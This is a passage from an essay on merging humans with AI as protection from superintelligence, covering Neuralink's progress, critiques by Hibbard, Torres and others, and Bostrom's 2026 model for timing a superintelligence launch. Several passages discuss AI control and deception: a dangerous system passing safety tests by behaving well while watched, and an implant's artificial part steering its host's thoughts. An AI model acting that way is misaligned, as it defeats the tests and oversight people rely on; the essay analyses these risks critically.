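A superintelligent machine might destroy us while pursuing a goal of its own, and one response to that risk is to merge with it. Kurzweil thinks merging would protect people from dangerous AI as well as extend their abilities. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, have made similar arguments. For this to work, brain interfaces have to arrive before superintelligence. The human part of a merged mind also has to stay in charge, and merged people have to be a match for machines that have no human part.

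### "It will be us"

In chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil writes that there will be "no absolute protection" against strong AI, his term for machine intelligence that matches and then exceeds ours. He also thinks "no purely technical strategy" can work, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around safeguards designed by a lesser one.

Kurzweil hopes to influence what AI values. He expects strong AI to come from many separate projects, and people to build it into their economy and eventually into their bodies and brains. "As such, it will reflect our values because it will be us," he writes. He argues that we should encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now, so that AI will inherit them. He also wants an open market in which customers have to accept each small step, because he thinks secret government programmes would push the most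 dangerous work underground.

Kurzweil admits that this advice is vague and "certainly not foolproof". He expects the mixture of biological and artificial intelligence to give way to a "postbiological era", in which he can only hope that our values will still have some influence. Even if merging works, it may protect us only for a while. In an imaginary conversation at the end of the chapter, he says that strong AI will defend us against hostile nanotechnology, but he agrees with Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, that this assumes the AI is "on our side".

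The argument's weak step is inferring that an AI "reflects our values" because it is "embedded in our bodies". A tapeworm lives inside a person and depends on them to survive, but it doesn't share their values. An artificial part of the brain would share them only if somebody designed or trained it to, and merging was supposed to solve the problem of how to do that.

### Hibbard's objections

In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) is puzzled that Kurzweil's main section on dangers includes scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI. When Kurzweil says that AI will be us, Hibbard asks, "But which of us?" He expects the wealthy and powerful to merge first, and everyone else to follow only if the first group allows it. Without regulation, the gap in intelligence between some people and others could be larger than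 the gap between us and our pets, and the more intelligent would keep all their competitive instincts. Hibbard adds that nuclear weapons are also under the control of "us", and nobody thinks this is a reason to leave them unregulated.

Kurzweil's book has an answer about cost, which is that information technologies soon become almost free. But a late start can matter even if the price falls to nothing. Suppose that the rich connect their brains five years before everyone else, and that the artificial part of each mind then doubles in capacity every sixteen months. When the others join, the rich are ahead by

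2^(60/16) ≈ 13 times,

and they stay thirteen times ahead for as long as everyone grows at the same rate.

Hibbard also asks why anyone would trust a free market with such a technology. He notes that Kurzweil had just joined Joy in opposing publication of the 1918 influenza genome, so for viruses Kurzweil preferred government secrecy to openness. Customers in a market can punish faults they detect, but if an implant slightly changed what its owners wanted, they might be satisfied with it and recommend it to others.

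Hibbard's last objection is to Kurzweil's claim that no technical strategy can work. He argues that a more intelligent machine would get around our safeguards only if it wanted to, so we should design machines with values that don't lead them to want this. These machines could then help find and eliminate any that other people built without such values. The goal seems right, but it is hard to achieve. In 2001 Hibbard proposed machines that would learn to recognise human happiness and try to increase it, and in 2012 he published a note about an error in that proposal. Developers would also have to check that a machine had the right values, and Bostrom argues that a dangerous machine could pass their tests.

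### Altman, Musk, and Sotala and Yampolskiy

In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, Altman calls a merger "probably our best-case scenario". He argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He would prefer one team whose members all care about one another. Otherwise, humans might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Musk has used the same comparison.

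Altman assumes that joining one species would end the conflict, but people already belong to one species and still fight wars. Peace depends on whether they want the same things and can share them. He thinks the merge has already begun, but if his examples show an early stage of it, merging has made people easier to control. He says that our phones "control us", social media determines how we feel, and nobody fully understands the algorithms behind it. He also admits that he became extremely addicted to the internet and had to make a real effort to resist.

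Musk's case is mainly about speed. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he said that an AI exchanging information at computer speeds would find talking to a person like talking to a tree. He wants implants to speed up the exchange so that AI can follow what people collectively want. Dazed's *Braaains* puts it more simply, saying that if AI is tethered to our brains, it may have to take us along.

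Investors now take the idea of merging with AI seriously. In January 2026, Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reported that the company Merge Labs had launched with $252 million. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists Altman as a founder in a personal capacity and describes the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence".

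The most careful assessment from AI safety researchers, Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), cautiously favours merging with machines. It surveys dozens of proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at human level or better, and lists merging among the five most promising in the medium term, alongside regulation and confinement. Sotala and Yampolskiy leave merging off their long-term list, preferring to teach machines human values and give them humanlike minds.

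Sotala and Yampolskiy are less impressed by Kurzweil's plan to surround AI with good values. Parents and teachers have had thousands of years of practice and still can't reliably pass on values to children, whose minds work much like their own. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that integrating AI into society would work only if AI improved slowly and some AIs already had the right values and could restrain the rest. In that case, it makes more sense to work on building safe AI directly.

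### Bostrom's doubts about implants

Bostrom thinks brain–computer interfaces are unlikely to lead to superintelligence, according to *SRG 4*, an online reading group's guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He doesn't object to enhancing the brain, though, and in Marketplace's *Will AI eventually let us enhance our own brains?* (2017), he mentions improving our biological abilities as one possible route to superintelligence.

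Medical risk is one reason healthy people may avoid brain implants. Surgery can cause infections or bleeding, electrodes can move, and patients can lose some of their mental abilities. A paralysed patient may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person has more to lose and can already get most of the benefits from an ordinary computer. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, interviewed in IEEE Spectrum's *The Ethics of Using Brain Implants to Upgrade Yourself*, expects the "scariness factor" of brain surgery to put some people off.

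More importantly, Bostrom argues that our thinking is limited by how well the brain makes sense of information, not by how fast information reaches it. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. A student who can't follow a page of quantum mechanics would not understand it any better if an implant delivered the page in a millisecond. To think faster, she would need to upgrade the parts of her brain that do the understanding, which make up nearly all of it. Bostrom remarks that replacing that much of the brain would amount to artificial general intelligence.

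Kurzweil could reply that he wants to add new layers of artificial neurons, not just a faster connection, and that would do what Bostrom says is necessary. But engineers would first have to build artificial neurons that could do a person's most abstract thinking, and anyone who had these could also run them in a data centre without connecting them to a person. Merging would therefore require the technology it was meant to protect us from.

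### What brain implants can do in 2026

In January 2024, Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since 2016, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. In *The Merge*, a cover story for *LIFE*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a disc of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed threads covered in electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement. He could then move a cursor by thinking about it.

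Two years later, in January 2026, there were 21 participants worldwide, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's own figures. On the last day of 2025, Musk had written that "high-volume production" and almost entirely automated surgery would begin in 2026, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reported. At the end of October 2026, Tesla Mag's updated page still gave the January count as its latest, and no regulator had approved the device for use outside trials.

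The trials have helped the people in them. Some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, and one has fed himself with a robotic arm. In July 2026 Neuralink showed a participant driving an electric wheelchair, but *420亿估值背后* (2026), an analysis from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, stresses that the company still has to prove the implant is safe and effective. In a separate study of two people, a participant with a spinal cord injury typed 22 words a minute and got about one word in sixty wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

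Neuralink reports no serious harm from the device, but the hardware has been unreliable. Some of Arbaugh's threads pulled out of position, and in the next patient 39% of the electrodes worked (Popular Science, *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*). The company says the signal improved in 18 of the 20 people who came after Arbaugh. Each implant has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 84 million neurons in the brain.

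Nobody knows how fast a connection would have to be for a brain and a machine to work as one mind. The best natural comparison is the link between the two halves of the brain, which has about 200 million nerve fibres. After surgeons cut these fibres to treat severe epilepsy, one half of the brain may have information that the other lacks. If each fibre carries only one bit a second, a deliberately low guess, the link would carry about 200 million bits a second.

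| Connection | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Implants in three volunteers, Stanford, 2017 | 1.4 to 3.7 |
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| One Neuralink participant, in his first week | more than 10 |
| Paradromics implant | more than 200 |
| Human eye to brain | about 10 million |
| Between the two halves of the brain | perhaps 200 million |

The Paradromics figure comes from the company's own preprint, which its *Think Fast* summarises. The company played sounds to sheep with the implant and worked out from their brain activity which sounds they had heard. The test is good evidence that the hardware can pick up more information, but it doesn't show that a person could send messages at that speed.

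Going from 10 bits a second to 200 million takes about 24 doublings. The best rate achieved in people rose from 3.7 to a little over 10 in about nine years, doubling roughly every six years. At that pace, implants would need about 150 years. If the rate doubled every year instead, they would reach 200 million around 2050. Musk is more optimistic, and in 2024 he suggested that implants might reach a million bits a second in about five years.

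Implants may also be limited in how much they can usefully read. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people choose their actions at only about 10 bits a second, whether typing, talking or playing a video game. If so, an implant that reads people's intentions can't become much faster than a mouse, however many electrodes it has. Today's implants also carry this information only out of the brain, while a merger would require the machine to put thoughts in as well.

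### Would the interfaces arrive in time?

Even on Kurzweil's dates, human-level AI would arrive several years before the merger, so merging would not yet protect people when they had the least experience with such machines.

Implants in the head also spread slowly, even when they work well. American regulators approved the cochlear implant, which stimulates the hearing nerve of deaf people, in 1984, and the number implanted worldwide didn't reach a million until about 2022. If the number of people with Neuralink implants doubled every year from 21, it would pass a million after about 16 years and eight billion after 29.

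Kurzweil expects superhuman AI to speed up the merger by designing better interfaces. But then an AI we couldn't yet trust would be designing devices that connect directly to our brains. We wouldn't need the merger to protect us from a trustworthy AI, and an untrustworthy one would gain access to billions of minds. Kurzweil recognises some of this danger. He writes that once software runs in our brains, the stakes of a computer virus will be "immeasurably greater", and that governments will sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor that software.

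Merging is more likely to happen in time if AI improves slowly, or if governments hold back superintelligence until the interfaces are ready. Holding it back would require the kind of agreement that Kurzweil thinks nobody can enforce.

### Which part would decide?

Suppose the interfaces do arrive in time, and the artificial part of Maria's mind thinks a thousand times faster than her brain. If she takes five seconds to consider a question, the artificial part has had the equivalent of 83 minutes. It has compared the options, predicted what she will say and prepared the arguments most likely to persuade her. Maria can still refuse, but she can't check much of what she is agreeing to.

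A slow decision-maker can still direct a fast organisation. The head of a company with 100,000 employees gives only a few instructions a day, and most of them reach the right people. But this works because the employees broadly want to do what she asks, or at least want to keep their jobs. If they were all secretly working for a rival, a faster telephone wouldn't help her. Similarly, a faster connection to AI can let us tell the machine more precisely what we want, but it can't make the machine pursue it.

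Musk's best argument that merging could protect us is an analogy with the brain. The older parts that produce hunger, fear and lust are much simpler than the cortex, which does our reasoning, yet much of the cortex's work goes into satisfying them. He hopes AI could become a third layer that serves the other two in the same way. The analogy is somewhat encouraging, because it shows that a more intelligent part doesn't always take over. But the two parts of the brain evolved together and can't survive without each other, whereas an artificial layer could survive without a brain. People also use their intelligence to satisfy old drives in new ways, such as using contraception to have sex without having children. An artificial layer could similarly satisfy someone's wish to succeed by giving them only the feeling of success.

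The interface could make this harder for Maria to notice. OpenAI expects future interfaces to use AI that can "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. When a phone suggests the next word, the user sees it before accepting it. But if an implant completed Maria's thought and made her feel that she had thought it herself, she would have no reason to object.

Kurzweil says that a greater intelligence will always get around the safeguards of a lesser one, which is a problem for the idea that merging with AI would protect humans. In a merged mind, the artificial part is the greater intelligence, so by his premise the brain can't restrain it. If he is wrong and a lesser intelligence can sometimes control a greater one, then people might be able to control AI without merging with it.

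### Machines with no human part

Even if everyone who merged stayed in charge of their own mind, somebody could still build an AI that wasn't connected to anybody. Such a machine would have an advantage, because it would never have to wait for a brain. Suppose that a merged person does 99 per cent of her thinking artificially, at *s* times human speed, and the other 1 per cent in her brain at the normal speed. Her overall speed is then

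1 / (0.01 + 0.99/*s*)

times that of an ordinary human.

| Speed of the artificial part | Speed of the merged person | Speed of a machine with no human part |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 91 times | 1,000 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

A person whose brain still does 1 per cent of her thinking can never exceed 100 times human speed, however fast the artificial part runs. If she does that last 1 per cent artificially too, she keeps up with the machines, but her brain no longer decides anything. The uploads in Bostrom's scenario face the same pressure when they rent programs to do their thinking.

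A purely artificial system could also multiply much faster. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that AIs that can copy themselves and coordinate well might gain an advantage over people without being more intelligent. Starting a new copy on a spare computer takes minutes, while raising a child and operating on her brain takes decades.

Merged people might still be far enough ahead to stop dangerous machines, especially if they merged early and controlled most of the world's computers. They could pass laws against AI with no human part, and they would be better at detecting it than we are. But much of the protection would then come from laws and monitoring, which Hibbard already recommended. A smaller benefit seems more likely. Hyperdimensional's *I love those who do not know how to live* argues that people will need to fuse with machines to keep their collective grasp on the world. An interface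 that helped an inspector understand an AI company's records would be useful even if she could never match the AI.

### Torres: the merger would be an extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former transhumanist, argues that merging wouldn't save humanity even if everything went to plan. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) writes that uploaded people would have no bodies, would never age, and could share memories and personality traits so easily that the boundaries between them would start to disappear. Torres concludes that they would be a new species of "digital posthumans", so if everyone became one, there would be no humans left. In Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres says that Altman is therefore telling humanity to avoid extinction by going extinct, and calls him a "pro-extinctionist".

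This argument works much better against uploading than against implants. A woman with a brain implant still has a human body, and any baby she has will be an ordinary human without an implant. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to upload his brain, but he called this the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, and his blog post mentions much milder ones. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to "augment and elevate people", not replace them. Torres suspects he meant to calm the public. In any case, Kurzweil's postbiological era would have no biological humans if everyone took part.

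Transhumanists can accept that prediction but deny that the outcome would be a disaster. Kurzweil calls opposition to any change in human nature "fundamentalist humanism", and expects it to fail because people will want the treatments that come with the change. By Bostrom's definition, a species that turned into flourishing posthumans would not have suffered an existential disaster. After all, earlier human species evolved into later ones, and nobody thinks this wronged members of the earlier species.

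In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. A successful merger could cause the first without the second. Torres and the transhumanists can agree on this and still disagree about whether it would be bad. It would certainly be bad if uploading killed each person and produced a copy, and whether it would do so is an old problem of personal identity.

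Torres's argument about people who would be left out is stronger. Torres thinks most people wouldn't choose to become software, and that the billionaires who owned the computers wouldn't let the poor join them anyway. The claim about billionaires is doubtful, since companies usually make more money by selling to billions of people than to a few thousand. But falling prices wouldn't help people who refused to merge. If Moravec is right about competition, they could lose their land and livelihoods to those who had merged, so the merger wouldn't protect them. Altman wants everyone on one team, but he doesn't explain what would happen to people who didn't want to join it.

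## Bostrom in 2026: when the risk may be worth taking

If merging with machines offers little protection, people still have to decide whether and when to build superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that even a high risk of extinction is often worth accepting for the sake of people now alive. He still thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, but he adds that we will all die anyway without it, and that it might prevent this.

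Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas some critics compare it to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient will probably live for several more months, with a small risk of dying each day. The operation could kill her at once, but if it succeeds she gains many healthy years. She could wait for a better surgeon, but she might die first. The disease stands for ageing and everything else that now kills 170,000 people a day.

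Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, judging outcomes by their effects on particular people, in this case those already alive. He leaves out possible future generations and what he calls "arcane" matters, such as whether we live in a simulation. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and that an overall judgement about the best timing would have to consider other factors.

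### The simplest model

Suppose that people have L years left on average without superintelligence and M years after a successful launch, and that launching has a probability p of killing everyone immediately. Launching now gives people (1 − p)M years on average, so it raises their life expectancy if

(1 − p)M > L, which means p < 1 − L/M.

Bostrom sets L at 40 years, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For M, he supposes that new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for about 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average, and the limit is

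p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

At a risk of 96 per cent, launching still gives people an average of 56 more years of life, compared with 40 without superintelligence. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

The gamble is more extreme than it looks from the average, because everybody dies at once in 96 cases out of 100. Someone could refuse it without miscalculating, since she may value her thousandth year less than her next one. The model also includes only two choices, launching now or never launching.

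### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the yearly risk after it (1/1,400). The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and declines at a rate r. If the launch happens after t years, people can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years. The first term counts the years they live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of being alive at the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years they would gain. E(t) is highest when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

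p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If research cuts the remaining risk by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk falls to 19 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, another year of research raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent, a relative gain of a tenth, while only one person in forty dies waiting. At a risk of 10 per cent, another year raises the chance of success from 90 to 91 per cent, which doesn't make up for the deaths.

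An early launch is best when research reduces the risk either very quickly or very slowly, and the longest waits are best at rates in between. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best wait is 1.7 years if research cuts the risk by 90 per cent a year, because the work is soon done. If research cuts it by only 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch immediately, because waiting helps too little.

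The table gives the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
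| Life after the launch is twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Each extra year adds less value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. It changes the simplest model far more than it changes these waiting times. At 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years now, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. The limit on acceptable risk then falls from 97 per cent to

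1 − 18.2/32.6 ≈ 44 per cent.

The 97 per cent limit therefore applies only to people who care as much about the year 3000 as about next year. If life after the launch is twice as good, the limit rises again to about 72 per cent.

The last row allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom uses a typical measure of this reluctance from health economics, by which a life 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. If the risk started at 50 per cent, even people this cautious would launch after 8.4 years, with a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone.

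### Whose interests count more

The best time to launch also depends on a person's age and health. Suppose a grandmother expects to live another 8 years and her grandson another 60. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the formula for E(t) implies that she should want a launch once the risk is below 54 per cent, while he should wait until it reaches 13 per cent. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, she would launch today, but he would wait nearly 13 years, and she would probably die before then.

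Bostrom argues that a policy giving priority to the worse off should lean towards the grandmother. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch, and many can't wait for a safer one. Love between relatives doesn't clearly change this, since she may want to protect her grandson and he may want to save her.

The grandson would have priority instead if about seventy years were a full life and further years added little, because the grandmother would already have had her share and he could lose most of his. Bostrom rejects this "full cup" view. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age because of illness, loneliness and lost independence, which a successful superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of their next year they would trade for perfect health. Over two-thirds would part with a month or less.

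### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly until they have artificial general intelligence (AGI), then be ready to pause before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to be most productive just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now. Research cuts the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent a year for the five years after that, and 2 per cent a year from then on. A starting risk of 50 per cent would fall to about 35 per cent in under four months and to 26 per cent after sixteen months. Another five years of research would lower it only to 20 per cent, so the best pause is about sixteen months. If the risk starts at 80 per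 cent, the best pause is a little over six years.

He also considers whether people should shorten the time before AGI if they could. Suppose that AGI is ten years away, the risk is 50 per cent, and research will cut that risk by 5 per cent a year in the meantime. In his model, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for sixteen months and then launch, almost nine years ahead of schedule.

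This assumes that the only harm in hurrying is that people do less safety research. In a real race, developers might also become careless or see their competitors catch up, and they might then be unable to pause. Bostrom says the leading company is a few months ahead. It could complete the first four months of his pause, but it would probably lose its lead before the sixteen months were over.

Another version of the model includes safety tests, so people choose how to respond to the results instead of setting a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. But Bostrom assumes that a system with an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe fails a test 80 per cent of the time. If his earlier argument about the treacherous turn is right, some of the most dangerous systems would pass every time,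 because they would know to behave well while people were watching.

### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could move research from civilian companies into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance explosively once the pause ends, before society has had time to adapt to weaker systems.

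A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but always decides to wait a little longer. Even if no one wavered like the swimmer, the pause could keep being extended. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have good reasons to wait another few decades.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might lead to more military research or help someone seize power. A strictly enforced global ban might avoid some of these dangers, but it would leave nowhere for research to continue, so a mistaken ban could last indefinitely. Bostrom does see a possible role for limited agreements. For example, the United States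 and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

These dangers are plausible, and some resemble Kurzweil's objections to Joy's plan. But Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so the number of dangers he lists is weak evidence that a pause would do more harm than good.

### What people would gain

The benefits Bostrom counts in 2026 are mostly medical. Doctors might regrow neurons destroyed by Alzheimer's, kill every cell of a tumour without side effects, and restore old people to youthful health. None of this requires uploading or merging with a machine. An 80-year-old who recovers the body she had at 25 has survived in the ordinary sense, so the puzzle about copies doesn't arise. As Vinge saw, it is harder to say whether she would still be the same person in a thousand years.

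Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about whether life would still be worth living in such a world. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says Bostrom argues that life can remain meaningful even with extreme abundance and no need to work. Häggström suspects that most readers will find the scenarios repellent. Chess provides some evidence for Bostrom's view, since people still love it although computers have beaten the best players for decades. A doctor who valued being needed by her patients may find it harder to replace her work with something else.

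If life after the launch were only half as good as life now, the limit on acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall only from 97 to 94 per cent. But if people also discounted the future by 3 per cent a year, launching wouldn't be worthwhile even with no risk.

### Counting future people

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. As Bostrom recalls in a note to the 2026 paper, he showed then that even a very long delay can be best if it lowers existential risk. Suppose that humanity could flourish for a billion years. A one-year delay loses a billionth of that future, but a cut of one percentage point in the risk of extinction saves, on average,

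0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million years.

A delay of up to ten million years would therefore be worth it. In practice, something else might destroy humanity during such a long wait. If we suppose that the risk from other causes is 0.1 per cent a year, we can compare the two ethical premises directly. Someone who cares about humanity's whole future should launch when the risk of catastrophe falls to

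0.001/(0.001 + 0.105) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

The starting risk in the next table is 20 per cent, and research again cuts it by 10 per cent a year.

| Whose future counts | Yearly risk of losing it while waiting | Risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |

The two rows assume the same technology and the same pace of safety research. The best wait is about forty times as long in the second row because humanity can outlive its present members. Binder (2021) reached a similar result in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. He found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk.

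Bostrom's new paper is therefore compatible with his old one. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group's guide to his 2014 book, he had already observed there that a person-affecting view favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century.

### Is this the right premise?

Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey tactic", advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom's vivid comparison with surgery encourages readers to support rapid development, but he can say that he was only exploring one ethical view. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work.

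The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his own overall position. He thinks it may deserve some weight in a more complicated view, like a party in a "moral parliament", so its implications are worth working out.

This is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but another critic in the discussion argued that the premise is too implausible to be useful. On that premise, earlier generations should have gambled everything on the faintest hope of immortality. The critic also imagined everyone becoming infertile but otherwise living happily until they died. Almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, but on the paper's premise the end of humanity would not itself be a loss.

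Bostrom answered that governments, though inconsistent, come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. They spend far more on current services than on preventing climate change, and they leave large debts to their successors. That may be true, but most people probably fall between the two extremes, and even a little concern for the future makes a large difference. One reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and research that cuts it by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6 per cent.

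### Longer lives without superintelligence

Other critics in the discussion objected that people might live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom analyses eight scenarios for the pace of safety research, but he doesn't estimate the chance that ordinary medicine will slow ageing in the next few decades. He does model a sudden fall in death rates as a variation on his main results, and finds that it makes longer waits worthwhile.

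Suppose new treatments raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 to 200 years. In the basic model, they should wait until the risk of catastrophe fell to about 4 per cent instead of 19. If the risk started at 20 per cent, the best wait would be almost 16 years instead of 8 months. People who expected the treatments would already have a reason to wait longer.

Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would justify slower AI development, but that it had been slow so far. Kurzweil's failed forecast about life expectancy supports him. Bostrom also hopes that AI short of superintelligence will speed up this research, which he considers another reason to pause late instead of now. He gave a similar answer about cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods already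 preserve people well enough, but almost nobody uses them. He added that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill people during a long wait.

One commenter pointed out that the models leave out outcomes worse than death. For example, a few powerful people might use a perfectly obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in servitude. If the chance of this is 10 per cent, and each of the resulting 1,400 years is as bad as an ordinary year is good, the limit in the simplest model falls from 97 to 77 per cent. It would fall further if those years were even worse, and longer lives would make such an outcome more terrible.

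### Consent

In the surgery comparison, a patient chooses whether to risk her own life. Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts they would get it, because he expects most people to reject even a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000.

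Bostrom hasn't answered Häggström directly in that discussion, but he did answer Kulveit, who said the analysis replaced the patient's wishes with the judgement of a social planner. Bostrom wrote that working out the consequences of a choice doesn't settle who should make it. A doctor can calculate the risks of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. He also expects the real decision-making process to be far from ideal, so he wants to help people see how they should try to influence it.

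That answers Kulveit's complaint about the calculations, but the comparison with surgery still fails in an important way, because a surgeon can operate on the grandmother without endangering her grandson, whereas a superintelligence that went wrong would kill them both. Waiting also harms someone who hasn't agreed to it, since she may die before the treatment arrives. But we usually think it is worse to expose someone to a deadly risk without his consent than to fail to save someone else from a disease. If so, her need for the treatment doesn't entitle anyone to risk his life.

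## How collected volumes record the debate

Bostrom answered critics of his 2026 paper in the same online discussion, so a reader can follow both sides on one page. The older texts are scattered across magazines, journals and popular books, and none of the seven anthologies in the table includes all four men. Kurzweil appears in five, Bostrom in four, Joy in one and Fukuyama in none.

| Volume, editors and year | Purpose | Texts by the four men | Do critics answer them directly? |
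|---|---|---|---|
| *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (Richards, 2002) | To debate whether a machine can have a mind | Kurzweil: an opening essay and replies to his critics | Yes, and he replies to each |
| *H±: Transhumanism and Its Critics* (Hansell and Grassie, 2011) | To start a dialogue between transhumanists and scholars who distrust them | Bostrom: "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" | No, the transhumanists answer the critics |
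| *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor, Søraker and Steinhart, 2012) | To turn claims about the singularity into ones that evidence could refute | Kurzweil: a short commentary | Yes, one chapter argues that his singularity can't happen |
| *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013) | To collect the movement's main texts | Bostrom: "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up"; Kurzweil: "Progress and Relinquishment" | No |
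| *Science Fiction and Philosophy*, second edition (Schneider, 2016) | To teach philosophy through science fiction | Kurzweil: extracts on identity and the singularity; Bostrom: an essay on whether we live in a simulation | Yes, Schneider criticises Kurzweil's theory of identity |
| *The Technological Singularity* (Callaghan, Miller, Yampolskiy and Armstrong, 2017) | To ask how people could reach advanced AI safely | None | Not applicable |
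| *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (Yampolskiy, 2018) | To introduce the problem of controlling AI to a technical readership | Joy: "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us"; Kurzweil: a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*; Bostrom: two papers, one with Eliezer Yudkowsky | Kurzweil answers Joy, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky briefly answer Kurzweil |

### Kurzweil and his critics in 2002

When Joy heard Kurzweil and Searle arguing in a hotel bar, they had just been on a panel together, as he recalls, at a conference run by the writer George Gilder. Gilder had co-founded the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that a designer must have shaped living things. The institute turned Kurzweil and Searle's debate into a book, *Are We Spiritual Machines?*, edited by its fellow Jay Richards.

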